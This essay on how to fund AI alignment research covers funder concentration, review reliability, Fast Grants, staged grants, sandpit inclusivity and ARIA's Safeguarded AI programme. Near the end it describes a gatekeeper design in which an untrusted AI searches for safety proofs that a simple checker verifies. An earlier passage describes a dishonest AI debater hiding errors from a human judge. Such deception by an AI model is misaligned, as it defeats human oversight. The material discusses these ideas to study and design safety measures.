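An FRO settles its central premise before it hires anyone. People who doubt the premise are unlikely to apply, and employees who later check whether it still holds may lose their jobs if it doesn't. However, the same commitment can protect an unpopular idea long enough to test it. Ten FROs with different premises would make a varied portfolio even if nobody inside any of them disagreed, but such variety is unlikely if one person or organisation chooses all ten.

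### A small field with a dominant funder

Alignment seems especially exposed to shared assumptions because one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), supplies so much of the money. It makes most of its grants with money from the foundation Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it made more than 200 grants for technical AI safety in 2025, worth $157 million in total, compared with $46 million the year before.

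In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, argues that this concentration is dangerous. If a programme officer has a blind spot, a grantee may have no other funder to turn to. Lewars recalls strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. If this is common, organisations drop some ideas before anyone writes a proposal, and no study of review scores could detect the loss. Lewars acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he runs an advisory firm and a fund that could benefit if donors spread their money more widely.

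Lewars also says that Coefficient Giving spends at least ten times as much as almost every other AI safety funder. The gap with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder, may be smaller. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outsider's tally, puts that fund's 2025 grants at about $34 million, with 86% going to AI. That is about $29 million for AI, and Coefficient Giving's technical grants alone were more than five times as large. Neither figure includes what governments or AI companies spend on alignment research, so Coefficient Giving's share of the whole field's funding is unclear.

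In 2019 the same funder also gave $250,000 to a small summer programme that became MATS, which trains new alignment researchers. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Any funder that wants experienced mentors or reviewers will probably recruit some of these alumni. They may disagree about a great deal, but their shared training makes their errors more likely to be correlated.

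Coefficient Giving says it funds a variety of approaches, has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and supports work that seems useful across many possible futures. Its chief executive warns against the "strategic funder" trap of thinking it has all the answers and treating grantees almost like subcontractors. This policy is reasonable for disagreements that its staff know about, but it cannot protect against an assumption they all share.

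Much can depend on a single team's judgment. According to the letter, Coefficient Giving's technical staff concluded in early 2025 that useful research paradigms were no longer a main bottleneck in technical AI safety, and that money and talent were. Many agent theorists would disagree because they think the field still lacks the right concepts. The staff may be right, and they may fund these theorists anyway. But if they are wrong and fund too little of this work, few other funders could make up the shortfall.

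It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a group has agreed too easily. The chief executive at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as colleagues believed, but now assumes by default that rapid progress will continue. The letter cites measurements of AI capabilities as the reason, and they are a good reason, but years of working with people who already believed it could have led to the same change of mind.

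### Remedies and their evidence

Asking people to write down ideas before they talk is the easiest remedy and has the best evidence. Diehl and Stroebe recommend that people develop ideas alone, then meet to evaluate them. To avoid half-planned projects, sandpit organisers could ask for unsolved problems and useful methods on the first morning, and for projects only later in the week. Collecting the notes anonymously would also reduce the fear of being judged.

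Good evidence also supports scoring in private before any discussion. Boudreau describes an experiment at the Academy of Finland in which Fogelholm and colleagues assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 proposals. After discussion, the panels agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding in 42 cases. They would have agreed in 45 if each panel had averaged the private scores of its two reviewers for each proposal. The difference is negligible, but the meetings did not make decisions more consistent. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that Australia's medical research council got more reliable decisions in a randomised trial by using two independent panels. Both studies measure only consistency, and two panels with the same blind spot could agree on a wrong decision.

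Sandpit mentors would have to record a private score after each presentation from Wednesday onwards. The funder could also ask someone who had not attended to read the final proposals, although that person would not know what the mentors had learned about the teams.

A more radical remedy is to reserve one award for the project that most divides the mentors. *Choose Your Moments* supports this by arguing that averaging scores penalises novel ideas, but the experiment on hormone-disease proposals and Wang's study of conference papers don't support it. A funder that tries it should measure disagreement before the mentors confer, because conferring may reduce it. In Lane and colleagues' second competition, the average spread of scores for a proposal fell from 1.14 to 0.95 points after reviewers saw the invented scores.

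Only separate decision-makers with different views can do much to counter a shared assumption. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of recognising the merit of a strange but excellent project and supporting it. If five funders judge independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If all five hire from the same small network, the chance will be closer to 10%.

The same arithmetic applies to harmful projects, such as safety research that mainly helps companies build more dangerous systems. If each funder has a 10% chance of backing one by mistake, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five independent funders will. Lewars takes this objection seriously and replies that a few professional funders could share their assessments. But if funders share all their assessments, their opinions will start to converge, like those of reviewers who see each other's scores.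 They could share specific warnings about harm but withhold their opinions of a project's promise until each has decided whether to fund it.

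## What fast vetting misses and what slow vetting catches

Funders can warn each other about a harmful project only if someone has had time to notice the harm. Sandpit mentors have about two days between the first rough proposals and the final pitches, even if a written proposal follows weeks later. An ordinary competition can take more than a year. Whether the extra time improves decisions depends on how the funder uses it.

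A funder may want to know whether the plan is sound, whether someone has already done the work, whether the team is competent, whether reviewers have conflicts of interest, and whether the project could do harm. The table roughly shows how much a funder can find out in the time available.

| Check | Hours | Weeks | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical soundness | Obvious errors and missing steps | Specialists' reviews and the applicant's reply | Reworking a long proof or trying the key experiment |
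| Prior work | A literature search | Asking people who tried something similar and never published it | Little more |
| Competence | Past work and a phone call | References and an interview | Performance on a small first grant |
| Conflicts of interest | Links that people declare | Links that they don't declare | Little more |
| Possible harm | Obvious warning signs | Advice from critics and security specialists | What the early results make possible |

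A funder can do most of the reading and question-asking within a few weeks. Most checks that take months require someone to do part of the research, so a funder learns very little by spending those months waiting for a committee to meet.

AI tools can reduce reading time further. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that AI reviews supported decisions as well as human reviews did, at a tenth of the cost, and gave the funder useful information four months earlier. This is the funder's own account, and matching human reviewers is a modest achievement if those reviewers disagree with each other.

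### Thirteen months in a British competition

UKRI's cross-council scheme is a well-documented example of slow vetting. It had £65 million for projects spanning the subjects of at least two of UKRI's research councils, and used about 300 specially trained assessors. The first round opened in May 2023 and made its awards in June 2024. The second opened in September 2024, and UKRI dates its awards to March 2026, 18 months later. The official evaluation, *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (Davé, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), dates them to January.

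The first round attracted 979 short outlines. Staff ruled out 77 as outside the scheme's scope, and three assessors independently scored each of the others. Senior assessors then met to settle the cases where scores diverged, and UKRI invited 175 full applications. Three assessors had four weeks to read each application, discuss it online and agree on a single set of questions for the applicant. They scored it after seeing the answers, and a panel discussed each application for about 15 minutes.

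Examining any one application can have taken only a little of the 13 months. Much of the time must have gone on deadlines, matching assessors to applications, and waiting for every application to reach the same stage. UKRI then funded 18 applications outright and drew lots to choose another 18 from the 27 in the next band, so half of the awards were decided by lottery after a year of vetting had narrowed the field.

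The process did catch weak applications. About half of the first-round outlines ended up in the lowest band, and panels told UKRI that many of these merely applied a tool such as AI to another subject. Three readers could probably have spotted those outlines in a week. The questions put to applicants are a better reason to take time, because applicants used their answers to clear up misunderstandings. First-round assessors thought this stage at least as valuable as the panel meeting, though a fast funder could get some of the same benefit by phoning applicants.

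The evaluation cannot show that slow vetting chose better projects, because the projects had not yet produced publications to judge and nobody put the same applications through a faster process. UKRI also carried out part of the evaluation itself, alongside two outside contractors.

UKRI's Cross-Research Council Responsive Mode (CRCRM) pilot scheme evidently attracted novel proposals, but we don't know whether its assessors favoured them. UKRI says in a summary of the findings that the assessment process successfully identified highly novel applications. However, the evaluators compared all the scheme's applications, including the rejected ones, with projects that other UKRI programmes had funded. According to the technical annex in *Evaluation of the Cross-Research Council Responsive Mode (CRCRM) Pilot Scheme* (Davé, Martin and colleagues, 2026), there were too few winners to analyse their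 novelty separately. The winners did draw on a wider range of fields than the comparison projects.

### How far reviewers agree

The annex also reports the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between assessors. It is 1 if assessors give each application identical scores and around 0 if they agree no more than by chance, and it can be negative if they agree even less. The table shows the range across panels and the middle panel's value, which was calculated from the annex.

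| Stage | Lowest panel | Middle panel | Highest panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 outlines, scored for interdisciplinarity | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Round 1 outlines, scored for novelty and timeliness | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Round 1 full applications | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Round 2 outlines | −0.22 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Round 2 full applications | −0.14 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The figures for the second-round outlines understate how much assessors agreed. They cover only the 387 outlines left after staff removed those with consistently low scores, which included some of the clearest cases of agreement.

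Assessors agreed much more on full applications. By then they had more to read and had seen the applicants' answers. But they had also discussed each application online before scoring it, so part of the agreement may come from hearing each other's opinions rather than from better information, and the data can't show how much.

More independent reviewers would also make the scores more reliable. If single reviewers agree at a level of 0.2, the reliability of an average over k reviewers is

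reliability = 0.2k ÷ (1 + 0.2(k − 1))

Three reviewers give a reliability of 0.43, and twelve give 0.75. Twelve people can read a proposal in the same fortnight as three, so the extra reviewers add more work than delay.

A German experiment suggests that applicants could serve as reviewers. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) and the Volkswagen Foundation had applicants review one another's proposals in a competition with about 140 entries, and compared this with a conventional panel. According to RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*, the time to a final decision fell by more than half, while each proposal received at least three times as much reading time. In a field as small as alignment, however, applicants would often be judging direct rivals.

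### What scores predict

Reliable scores are useful only if they predict later results. The best-known evidence that they do is Li and Agha's *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), the source of the finding, mentioned earlier, that worse NIH scores went with fewer citations and patents. Li and Agha studied more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, and found that a score one standard deviation worse was also associated with 19% fewer high-impact publications. The relationship held after they controlled for applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so reviewers were not merely rewarding reputation.

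Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed these data in 2016. They looked only at the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20%, because NIH now funds few applications outside that range. Within this group, scores poorly predicted how productive a grant would be.

Both findings can be true. If scores and results were normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.3 across all applications, the correlation among the top-scoring tenth would be only about 0.13, because those applications have such similar scores. Reviewers may therefore be able to recognise weak proposals but not rank the strong ones. That supports a quick screen followed by a lottery more than it supports another round of meetings.

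Neither analysis could measure what rejected applicants would have achieved, and both relied on publications and citations in medicine. A score that predicts medical citations might do little to predict whether an alignment theory will apply to real systems.

### Fast Grants

Funders can decide much more quickly. In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen, the bioengineer Patrick Hsu and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, launched Fast Grants to pay for Covid-19 research. *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (a16z, 2021), the founders' account, reports that the application form took less than half an hour to complete and that the first applicants had a decision within 48 hours.

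Fast Grants kept its own vetting short by relying on vetting that others had already done. Applicants had to be leading research at an academic institution, which had presumably checked their competence when it hired them. According to *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, they also had to be already working on a project that could help with the pandemic within six months. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000, and recipients had to send only a short update each month.

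Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, handled more than 6,000 applications. The founders estimate that each reviewer spent 20 to 40 hours, which averages four to eight minutes of total reviewer time per application. At least three reviewers assessed every winning application, but an application could win even if only one or two of them were enthusiastic. The scheme made more than 260 grants, so about 4% of applications succeeded.

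The organisers slowed down after the first call. From July 2020 they allowed up to 14 days, because many of the obvious projects were already under way and the science had advanced enough to make closer analysis worthwhile.

When the founders surveyed recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. But the founders think it quite possible that most recipients would have found the money eventually, and estimate that some important work happened perhaps six months sooner.

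People who have just received money may also overestimate how much they needed it. Applicants to the cross-council scheme answered a similar question before they knew the outcome. Davé and colleagues found that 41% said they would have adapted their proposal for another of UKRI's open competitions without the scheme, 23% for a different funder and 20% for one of UKRI's strategic programmes. The two groups were in very different circumstances, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about the 64%.

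The founders don't report what happened to the rejected applicants or how many of the funded studies proved unreliable. They doubt that more reviewing time would have changed many of their decisions. They could have tested this by also giving a random sample of applications to a slower panel. InfluenceWatch, a website about advocacy groups and their donors, reports that several scientists, including infectious disease specialists, doubted that such hasty review could produce well-designed studies, but nobody seems to have checked whether they were right.

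Fast Grants had some clear successes, such as a Yale team's saliva test for Covid-19, which the team could compare directly with swab tests. But its founders say they mostly picked the most obvious bets. The scheme is therefore good evidence that a funder can quickly recognise urgent work by established scientists, but weak evidence about speculative research.

The scheme also relied on others to do most of the checking for harm. Ethics boards still had to approve the clinical trials it funded, and the founders complain that delays at these boards and similar university bodies meant very few trials took place. A fast funder of AI safety research usually cannot rely on ethics boards in this way, because they do not normally ask whether a study might help companies build more dangerous AI systems.

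Most funders would not need to move this fast. According to IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster Than the NIH*, two NSF schemes, one for urgent work and one for untested ideas, usually pay within a month without outside review, while review for a typical federal grant takes 9 to 12 months. A month is long enough for most checks that require only reading and asking questions.

### Staged funding

Staged funding, in which a small grant comes before a larger one, lets a funder look for weaknesses that appear only once the research begins. To illustrate what staged funding depends on, suppose a funder has £10 million and 4% of the proposals it receives would succeed if fully funded (both figures are invented).

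The funder could make 20 grants of £500,000 each. It would then expect 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 successes.

The funder could instead make 50 first grants of £100,000, for £5 million in total, and spend the other £5 million on grants of £500,000 for the best ten projects. It would expect two of the 50 projects to be good. If the first stage is informative enough that 70% of the good projects reach the final ten, the funder can expect 1.4 successes. The chance of at least one success rises from 56% to 76%.

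The result depends on early signs being informative:

| Share of good projects that reach the final ten | Expected successes with staged funding | Expected successes with 20 single grants |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 20% (the same as choosing at random) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If fewer than 40% of good projects pass the first stage, staged funding does worse than single grants, because the funder has spent half its money on a test that doesn't identify good projects reliably enough. At break-even, a good project is twice as likely to pass as an average one. If early results followed a normal distribution, good projects would have to look about 0.6 standard deviations better than the rest to reach 40%, and about 1.4 better to reach 70%.

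The example also assumes that the first grant does not reduce the size of the second. If the first £100,000 paid for work that the project needed anyway, the second grant could be £400,000, and the same money would fund the second stage of 12 projects instead of 10. On the other hand, a good team may break up while it waits for the second decision, and good ideas may look bad for the first year.

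This approach might have suited the nitrogen ideas lab's search for an oxygen-tolerant enzyme. A small first grant might have paid for the test that showed the bacterium did not fix nitrogen, before the funders committed the rest of the money. This is easier to see in hindsight, but the project depended on a single earlier report, which was a good reason to test that report's claim first.

Some alignment projects would also give informative early signs. A team building software for proving programs correct could try it on a small program, and a team studying the internals of models could look for a flaw someone else had planted. Theories of agents rarely allow comparable early tests, but £100,000 may cover most of a year's work for one theorist, so the funder may not need a second stage.

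### Errors that take months to find

A reviewer can often find a mistake in an alignment proof within weeks, but finding one in the assumptions that connect the mathematics to real AI systems can take much longer.

One example is debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about a question and a person judges the argument, in the hope that it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one. In late 2020, more than two years later, Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem that had come up in trials with human debaters. A dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that the honest one knows it contains an error but cannot find it. A panel with an extra three months would probably have missed this problem, because researchers noticed it by trying the method out.

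A funder with only a few weeks can still ask the theorist which result would make them abandon the approach, and ask a known critic for the simplest case in which the theory might fail. Working through that case would be a sensible use of a small first grant, and more informative than counting theorems.

Delay itself harms alignment research because AI systems change quickly. Someone who applied to the cross-council scheme in autumn 2024 with a plan to study the AI models of the time would have started work in 2026, after developers had replaced those models. The delay would have done much less harm to a project to prove a theorem about agents.

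Conflicts of interest are also harder to avoid. The cross-council scheme let its assessors apply for funding and handled conflicts case by case, which was practical because it had about 300 assessors. An alignment funder that excludes everyone who has worked with an applicant may have nobody left who understands the proposal. It could instead publish these connections and give at least one vote to a technically able person from another field.

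### Work that could also do harm

Some alignment work may also make AI systems more capable. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is useful for safety, but it also makes the model a better product. Software for checking proofs can help verify that a program is safe, but as the Lean project showed, AI companies can also use it to build stronger mathematical systems. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Companies might have made the same advance a few months later anyway, and a safety method only helps if people want to use it.

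When an ordinary grant fails, the funder loses the money, but it cannot take back a dangerous result that a funded project has published. A check for harm can therefore be justified even if it sometimes blocks good work. Suppose 2% of projects would each do as much harm as a successful project does good. Twenty single grants would then produce 0.8 expected successes and 0.4 expected harms, a net benefit of 0.4. A check that stops half of the harmful projects and a tenth of the good ones would leave 0.72 successes and 0.2 harms, a net benefit of 0.52. If fewer than about 0.8% of projects were harmful, the same check would reduce the net benefit. These figures are also invented, and they ignore what the funder could do with the money saved by stopping projects.

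Nobody knows what share of projects are harmful, so a funder should put most of its effort into the proposals with the clearest warning signs. It can find out in an hour whether a team plans to train a more capable model, release a dangerous one or publish a method for removing a model's safeguards. Any such proposal needs a few weeks of review by outside specialists, including someone sceptical of the project. A theorist who wants funding for a year to study definitions of agency can usually have an answer much sooner.

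Even with a long review before the award, funders cannot anticipate every result. So they can agree with the team in advance that it will report unexpected gains in capability, and that someone outside the team will read sensitive results before publication. A sandpit could add these conditions to its awards without lengthening the week.

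## Which researchers these formats leave out

Careful vetting doesn't help a researcher who never applied, or who had a good idea at a sandpit but never managed to explain it. These formats can lose people at six steps: the call for applications, selection, daily attendance, group discussion, team formation and the final pitch. Small disadvantages compound over these steps. If a quiet researcher had 90% of the average person's chance of getting past each one, their overall chance would be 53% of the average (0.9⁶). The 90% is invented, because funders rarely publish who drops out at each step.

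### Hearing of the call and being selected

Universities often employ staff who watch for funding calls, but independent researchers have to find them themselves. For one call in 2017, EPSRC used an online form to offer slots for pitching ideas, and the form was up for just 48 hours, according to the research funding blog Fundermental (2018). Most calls stay open longer. For example, NSF's ideas lab on engineering education accepted applications for nine weeks.

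Some sandpits exclude independent researchers. One recent UKRI sandpit, on access to social science data, was only for people based at an eligible UK research organisation, so an alignment theorist living on savings could not have applied. Two others, one on UKRI's own grant data and one on research metrics, were open to people with suitable expertise even if they had no postgraduate degree or university connection.

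EPSRC's emphasis on teamwork and clear explanation is reasonable for an event that produces mixed teams, but it may exclude the people who would find the week hardest. Even very positive survey responses from participants therefore reveal little about those people.

Few members of a group may attend even when the group is invited. EPSRC's call for a 2010 sandpit on geoengineering welcomed social scientists, but the organisers selected only two, according to *The EPSRC’s Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective*. We don't know how many applied, so we can't tell whether selection was the problem.

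### A Dutch study of exclusion

Tibboel, Pijpers and colleagues found no earlier work on whether sandpits make funding fairer, as they report in *Is the sandpit methodology a solution for disparities in research funding?* (2024). They studied one event in depth to identify possible mechanisms of exclusion. That event appears to be the sandpit on ethnic equality in universities that the Dutch Research Council (NWO) held on 27–30 June 2022, since Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The implementation of the sandpit methodology by research funding agencies* presents the two together. Four projects later shared €1.3 million, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023).

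The study's main concern is how people choose teammates. Researchers with permanent jobs, powerful networks, experience of winning grants and wealthy laboratories are attractive partners. Early-career researchers have less of this to offer and may miss out on the strongest teams. Women, people of colour and migrants from outside the West are better represented among junior researchers than senior ones, so a preference for senior partners also disadvantages these groups.

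Carers and people with heavy teaching loads may miss important conversations because networking continues over lunch and in the evening. Tibboel and colleagues also argue that the setting makes it harder for introverts, autistic people, people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and those who are very sensitive to noise or light to develop ideas. An inaccessible venue or a programme without time to rest can exclude people with physical impairments.

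They recommend that organisers reconsider who is eligible and how accessible the event is, and involve underrepresented groups in planning it. Facilitators should make sure everyone is heard throughout the event.

These mechanisms are plausible, but a study of one event cannot show how common they are, or whether ordinary grants exclude more people. At least two people without senior academic posts did well at the NWO event. The University of Groningen's *New research into achieving equity in Dutch academia* (2022) reports that a doctoral candidate and a university diversity officer attended and joined a team. Their team's topic, patterns of sameness in universities, matches one of the four winning projects. However, the event was about the experience of ethnic minorities, and both belonged to the group it was meant to help. A junior researcher might have less bargaining power at a sandpit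 on complexity theory.

### Attending every day

The requirement to stay for the whole event is demanding because the days can be very long. At a 2008 sandpit on low-carbon airports, activities ran from 9.00 to 18.00 and groups then worked late into the night, in some cases all night, according to a participant's account published by the University of Lincoln. Still, 19 of the 22 participants received some funding, from a studentship to the leadership of a large project.

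UKRI has made some of its newer events easier to attend. The *Equality Impact Assessment Form* for its 2024 sandpit on grant data lists the groups that the event might disadvantage and what the organisers planned to do about it. They required only two days in person, spread four sessions over two weeks, and ran sessions from 10.00 to 16.00 where possible. They also paid for travel, accommodation and some extra childcare. The *Equality Impact Assessment Form* for the 2026 sandpit on research metrics lists most of the same measures, along with experienced facilitators to support "inclusive conversations".

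The *Equality Impact Assessment Form* of May 2026, for the sandpit on social science data, requires only one day in person. It also notes that senior academics may be biased against people they see as less experienced, and asks for facilitation that lets everyone be heard. But none of the three assessments discusses quiet people, or people who find it hard to follow a fast discussion in their second language.

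All three are predictions the funder made before the event, and none includes figures on who applied, attended or won. UKRI planned to send a satisfaction survey to participants in the two metascience events. The survey could show whether the breaks were long enough, but it would not reach a parent who saw the dates and never applied.

### Speaking time and good ideas

A quiet participant would lose little if mentors could recognise good ideas regardless of who talked most. In *Investigating contributors to performance evaluations in small groups*, Nikoleizig, Schmukle and colleagues (2021) studied a similar question with 164 German students. Each student ranked 15 items by how useful they would be to a crew stranded on the Moon, then repeated the task in a group of four strangers. The researchers measured competence by comparing each student's solo ranking with NASA's ranking. Afterwards,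 the students rated their teammates' contributions, and three trained observers who knew NASA's ranking rated everyone from video recordings.

More competent students talked only slightly more than others in their group (a correlation of 0.22), but speaking time had a correlation of 0.67 with teammates' ratings and 0.78 with the observers'. The observers were impressed by talk even though they had training and knew the right answer. If all these measures followed a normal distribution, the more talkative of two group members would be the more competent one 57% of the time, but would get the higher rating from the observers 78% of the time. The observers would rate the more competent of the two higher only 64% of the time.

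Some of this is fair, because the ratings concerned each person's contribution to the group, and someone who says nothing contributes little, however clever they are. The study also cannot show that talking caused the high ratings. But in an older experiment cited by Nikoleizig and colleagues, Sorrentino and Boutillier planted an actor in several groups and varied how much he spoke. The more he talked, the better his teammates thought he had performed.

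Studies of leadership have had similar results. *Testing the babble hypothesis* (MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues, 2020) found that speaking time predicted who emerged as a group's leader, even after accounting for intelligence, personality and gender. In an experiment with 198 students in 38 teams on Zoom, described in LSU's *Research@Ourso* (2025), those who spoke more were also more likely to be seen as leaders.

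These were short tasks for students, and the Moon exercise had a known answer. Sandpit mentors have several days to notice when a fluent speaker has a weak idea, and they can read draft proposals. But a speculative project has no known answer, so mentors may rely more on how confident someone sounds. Nobody seems to have measured whether the people who talk most at sandpits have the best research ideas.

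### Finding a team and pitching

A researcher who speaks little can still win funding if a more talkative colleague joins them and does the presenting, so it matters who gets to know whom. Zajdela and colleagues found that at the Scialog conferences, a single half-hour session in a group of three or four made two strangers far more likely to apply together. At two of the four conferences they analysed, people who applied together had also known each other better beforehand.

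Organisers can therefore help newcomers by assigning these groups themselves instead of leaving people to meet at the bar. Neither time spent together nor earlier acquaintance had a clear effect on which proposals won funding, so assigned groups may not reduce quality. But each conference funded only five to eight proposals, too few to rule out a modest effect. Zajdela and colleagues also didn't measure whether assigned groups help quiet people as much as others.

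The final competition has attracted the strongest criticism. *'Sandpits' bring out worst in 'infantilised' researchers* (Corbyn, 2009) reports an objection from Thomas Docherty, a professor of English at the University of Warwick, that sandpits tried to manage conversation and treated researchers like noisy children. Another researcher said that a friend's account of a sandpit resembled reality television, with academics fighting over who would get the money. Susan Morrell, who ran the programme at EPSRC, replied that nobody had to attend, that sandpits had produced excellent results and that facilitators kept the competition under control.

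Alan Winfield, an associate dean at the University of the West of England, complained in a letter that Docherty had never been to a sandpit and that the other critic apparently hadn't either. Winfield found it exhilarating to think about big questions with 30 clever people. His letter is a good reason to discount the second-hand story, but people who enjoy sandpits are also more likely to go to them. Morrell's point that attendance is voluntary is weaker when a sandpit is the only way to get money a funder has reserved for a topic.

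### Different reasons for saying little

Organisers who notice only that someone is silent may choose the wrong remedy, because people stay silent for different reasons. A quiet person may be comfortable listening and speak only when they have something to add, whereas a shy person wants to speak but is afraid of being judged. Others may be exhausted, have missed the previous evening's conversation because of a sick child, or need a few more seconds to form a sentence in English.

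Some people speak up readily but prefer to work alone. *Making transdisciplinary funding more effective* (Meirmans, de Jong and Paul, 2025) reports on focus groups held in 2018 with 40 medical and natural scientists in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The scientists generally preferred European Research Council (ERC) grants, most of which go to individuals, to money for large consortia, and thought small collaborations started by researchers themselves were more productive. Many of the senior participants had been successful in winning grants, so less successful researchers might disagree.

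| Reason | What might help | What researchers have studied |
|---|---|---|
| Quietness | Written contributions and a turn for each person | Speaking time in student groups; Tibboel and colleagues discuss introverts at one sandpit |
| Shyness | Anonymous notes and smaller groups | Fear of judgment in brainstorming experiments |
| Disability | An accessible venue, captions and rest | Tibboel and colleagues' study of one sandpit |
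| Caring duties | Remote days, shorter hours and paid care | Tibboel and colleagues' study of one sandpit |
| Speaking a second language | Written drafts and slower discussion | Apparently nothing at sandpits; Nikoleizig and colleagues admitted only native German speakers |
| Preference for working alone | Individual grants | Meirmans and colleagues' focus groups, which were not about sandpits |

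### Who loses out under other formats

Applicants don't have to pitch for written peer review, but they often need a track record. Brunet and Muller, cited by Meirmans and colleagues, found that ERC panels judged applicants heavily on their publications, leadership and previous funding in the first round, and that some creative proposals might fail at that stage. The ERC broadened its criteria in 2024. EDI Caucus' *Long term casualised academics report for funders* (2025) explains that researchers on insecure contracts often cannot lead a grant at all, so work that was mostly theirs may list a colleague with a permanent job as its leader.

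Sandpits may give some of these people a better chance of funding. UKRI's 2024 and May 2026 assessments state that track record is not an explicit selection criterion. A talkative newcomer with no publications may therefore do better at a sandpit than in an ordinary competition, and a quiet professor may do worse.

Programme managers may overlook people outside their networks, because they mostly meet people already in the field during the laboratory visits and workshops they use to plan a programme. Goldstein and Kearney's data cover only people who submitted full proposals, so they can't be used to judge how serious this problem is. Applicants, though, need to persuade one manager, mostly in writing, and ARPA-E's managers gave little weight to scores for the team's qualifications.

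FROs make the heaviest demands on founders, who must raise the money and lead the team. But most staff are not founders, and a quiet engineer could spend five years building a tool without pitching to a funder.

### Routes for solitary theorists

A theorist who studies agents and works alone may have a project that is best done without a team, and good facilitation will not solve that problem. They could join a group at a sandpit to supply the definitions, but they might have to give up their own question to fit in. Some of these theorists would benefit from having to explain their work to engineers, but others would lose a week and return with a project they did not want.

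Organisers could start by asking applicants for a page on an unsolved problem and why it matters, alongside the questions about teamwork. They could then admit some people based on that page alone.

Remote days would help carers, some disabled people and anyone else who cannot be away for a week. They would help quiet people less, since talkative people dominate Zoom calls too. To include quiet people, organisers would also have to offer written discussion, where people can contribute without interrupting.

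Anonymous first drafts address the effect of speaking time more directly. Each team could submit two pages midweek, without names, for mentors to score before they hear any pitches. Alignment is a small field, so mentors will sometimes recognise the writer, and by midweek they will have heard many of the ideas. The funder could reduce this problem by also having someone who is not at the event score the drafts. If quiet people's projects regularly scored well on paper and lower after the pitches, the funder would have a reason to give the pitch less weight, though a pitch can also reveal real weaknesses.

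Reserving some money for individual applicants is probably the most useful way to include theorists who work alone. A funder with £2 million for a sandpit could set aside 10% for people who apply in writing and do not attend, enough to support two theorists for most of a year at £100,000 each. Reviewers would have to judge the first page without seeing the applicant's name or publications, because otherwise the money would tend to go to people who already do well in peer review. The funder could then phone the best candidates to check that they understood their own proposals.

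Little direct evidence supports any of these remedies. *The experimental research funders handbook*, from the Research on Research Institute, recommends long-term studies with baselines and control groups, ideally across several funders. A cheaper first step would be to record how many people from each group applied, were invited, attended, joined a team and won, and how much each person spoke. After a few events, the funder would know whether it was losing quiet researchers at selection, where a different form might help, or during the week.

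## What happened when alignment funders used these formats

The most ambitious attempts to fund alignment research in these ways have been in Britain. The fullest example is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the country's ARPA-style agency. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent five years working out how mathematics could make AI reliable, designed the programme and became its first director. By the summer of 2026, ARIA had cancelled the programme's largest award, replaced its director and shifted its focus mainly to cybersecurity. Explanations of these changes come mainly from ARIA and the programme's two directors, so they largely reflect the funder's own view.

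### The original plan

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, began with a weakness in the way companies test their models. They ask a model many questions, or get skilled people to provoke it into bad behaviour, and release it if little goes wrong. One failure is enough to show a problem, but a clean result reveals little about the questions nobody asked. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible situation:

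for every starting condition C in the set I: probability of unsafe behaviour ≤ p

Here, I is the set of situations the system might face, and p is the highest risk people will accept. The set can be infinite, so nobody can test every case, and the guarantee has to come from a mathematical proof.

According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple co-wrote, such a guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings, such as a power grid. The specification defines what must not happen there, and the verifier checks that the AI system meets the specification within the model.

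In Dalrymple's example of a specification, the AI controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming anyone who would have been safe if it had done nothing. This limits only the harm that the controller adds. The number also means little without a time period, since a risk of 1 in 10,000 per day would add up to 3.6% over a year.

The proof also applies only to the model of the grid. If the engineers forgot that a heatwave can cut the capacity of power lines, a dangerous controller could still pass. Dalrymple therefore wanted people to audit the models and wanted software to watch for signs that the real world no longer matched them.

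The whole arrangement is called a gatekeeper, and it works roughly like this:

1. AI systems help experts to write the world model and the specification, and people review every change.
2. Developers train an AI controller for the task.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
4. A small, simple program checks the proof, and the operators use the controller only if it passes.

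The last step uses the fact that checking a proof is easy even when finding one is very hard. People can let a powerful AI system search for a proof without trusting the system, because the checker will reject a false proof.

Some controllers are too complicated to prove safe in advance. For these, Dalrymple suggested checking before every action that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterward. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over.

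Dalrymple planned three technical areas, each addressing a different doubt. The tools were meant to show that safety could be defined precisely in the real world, the machine-learning work that a provably safe system could compete with an ordinary one, and the applications that organisations would use such systems. ARIA later moved research on how society should set the specifications into the tools area.

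| Work | Planned funding | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory: languages for models, specifications and proofs | Part of the remaining £12 million | 22 projects, of which 15 were active and 7 closed in August 2026 |
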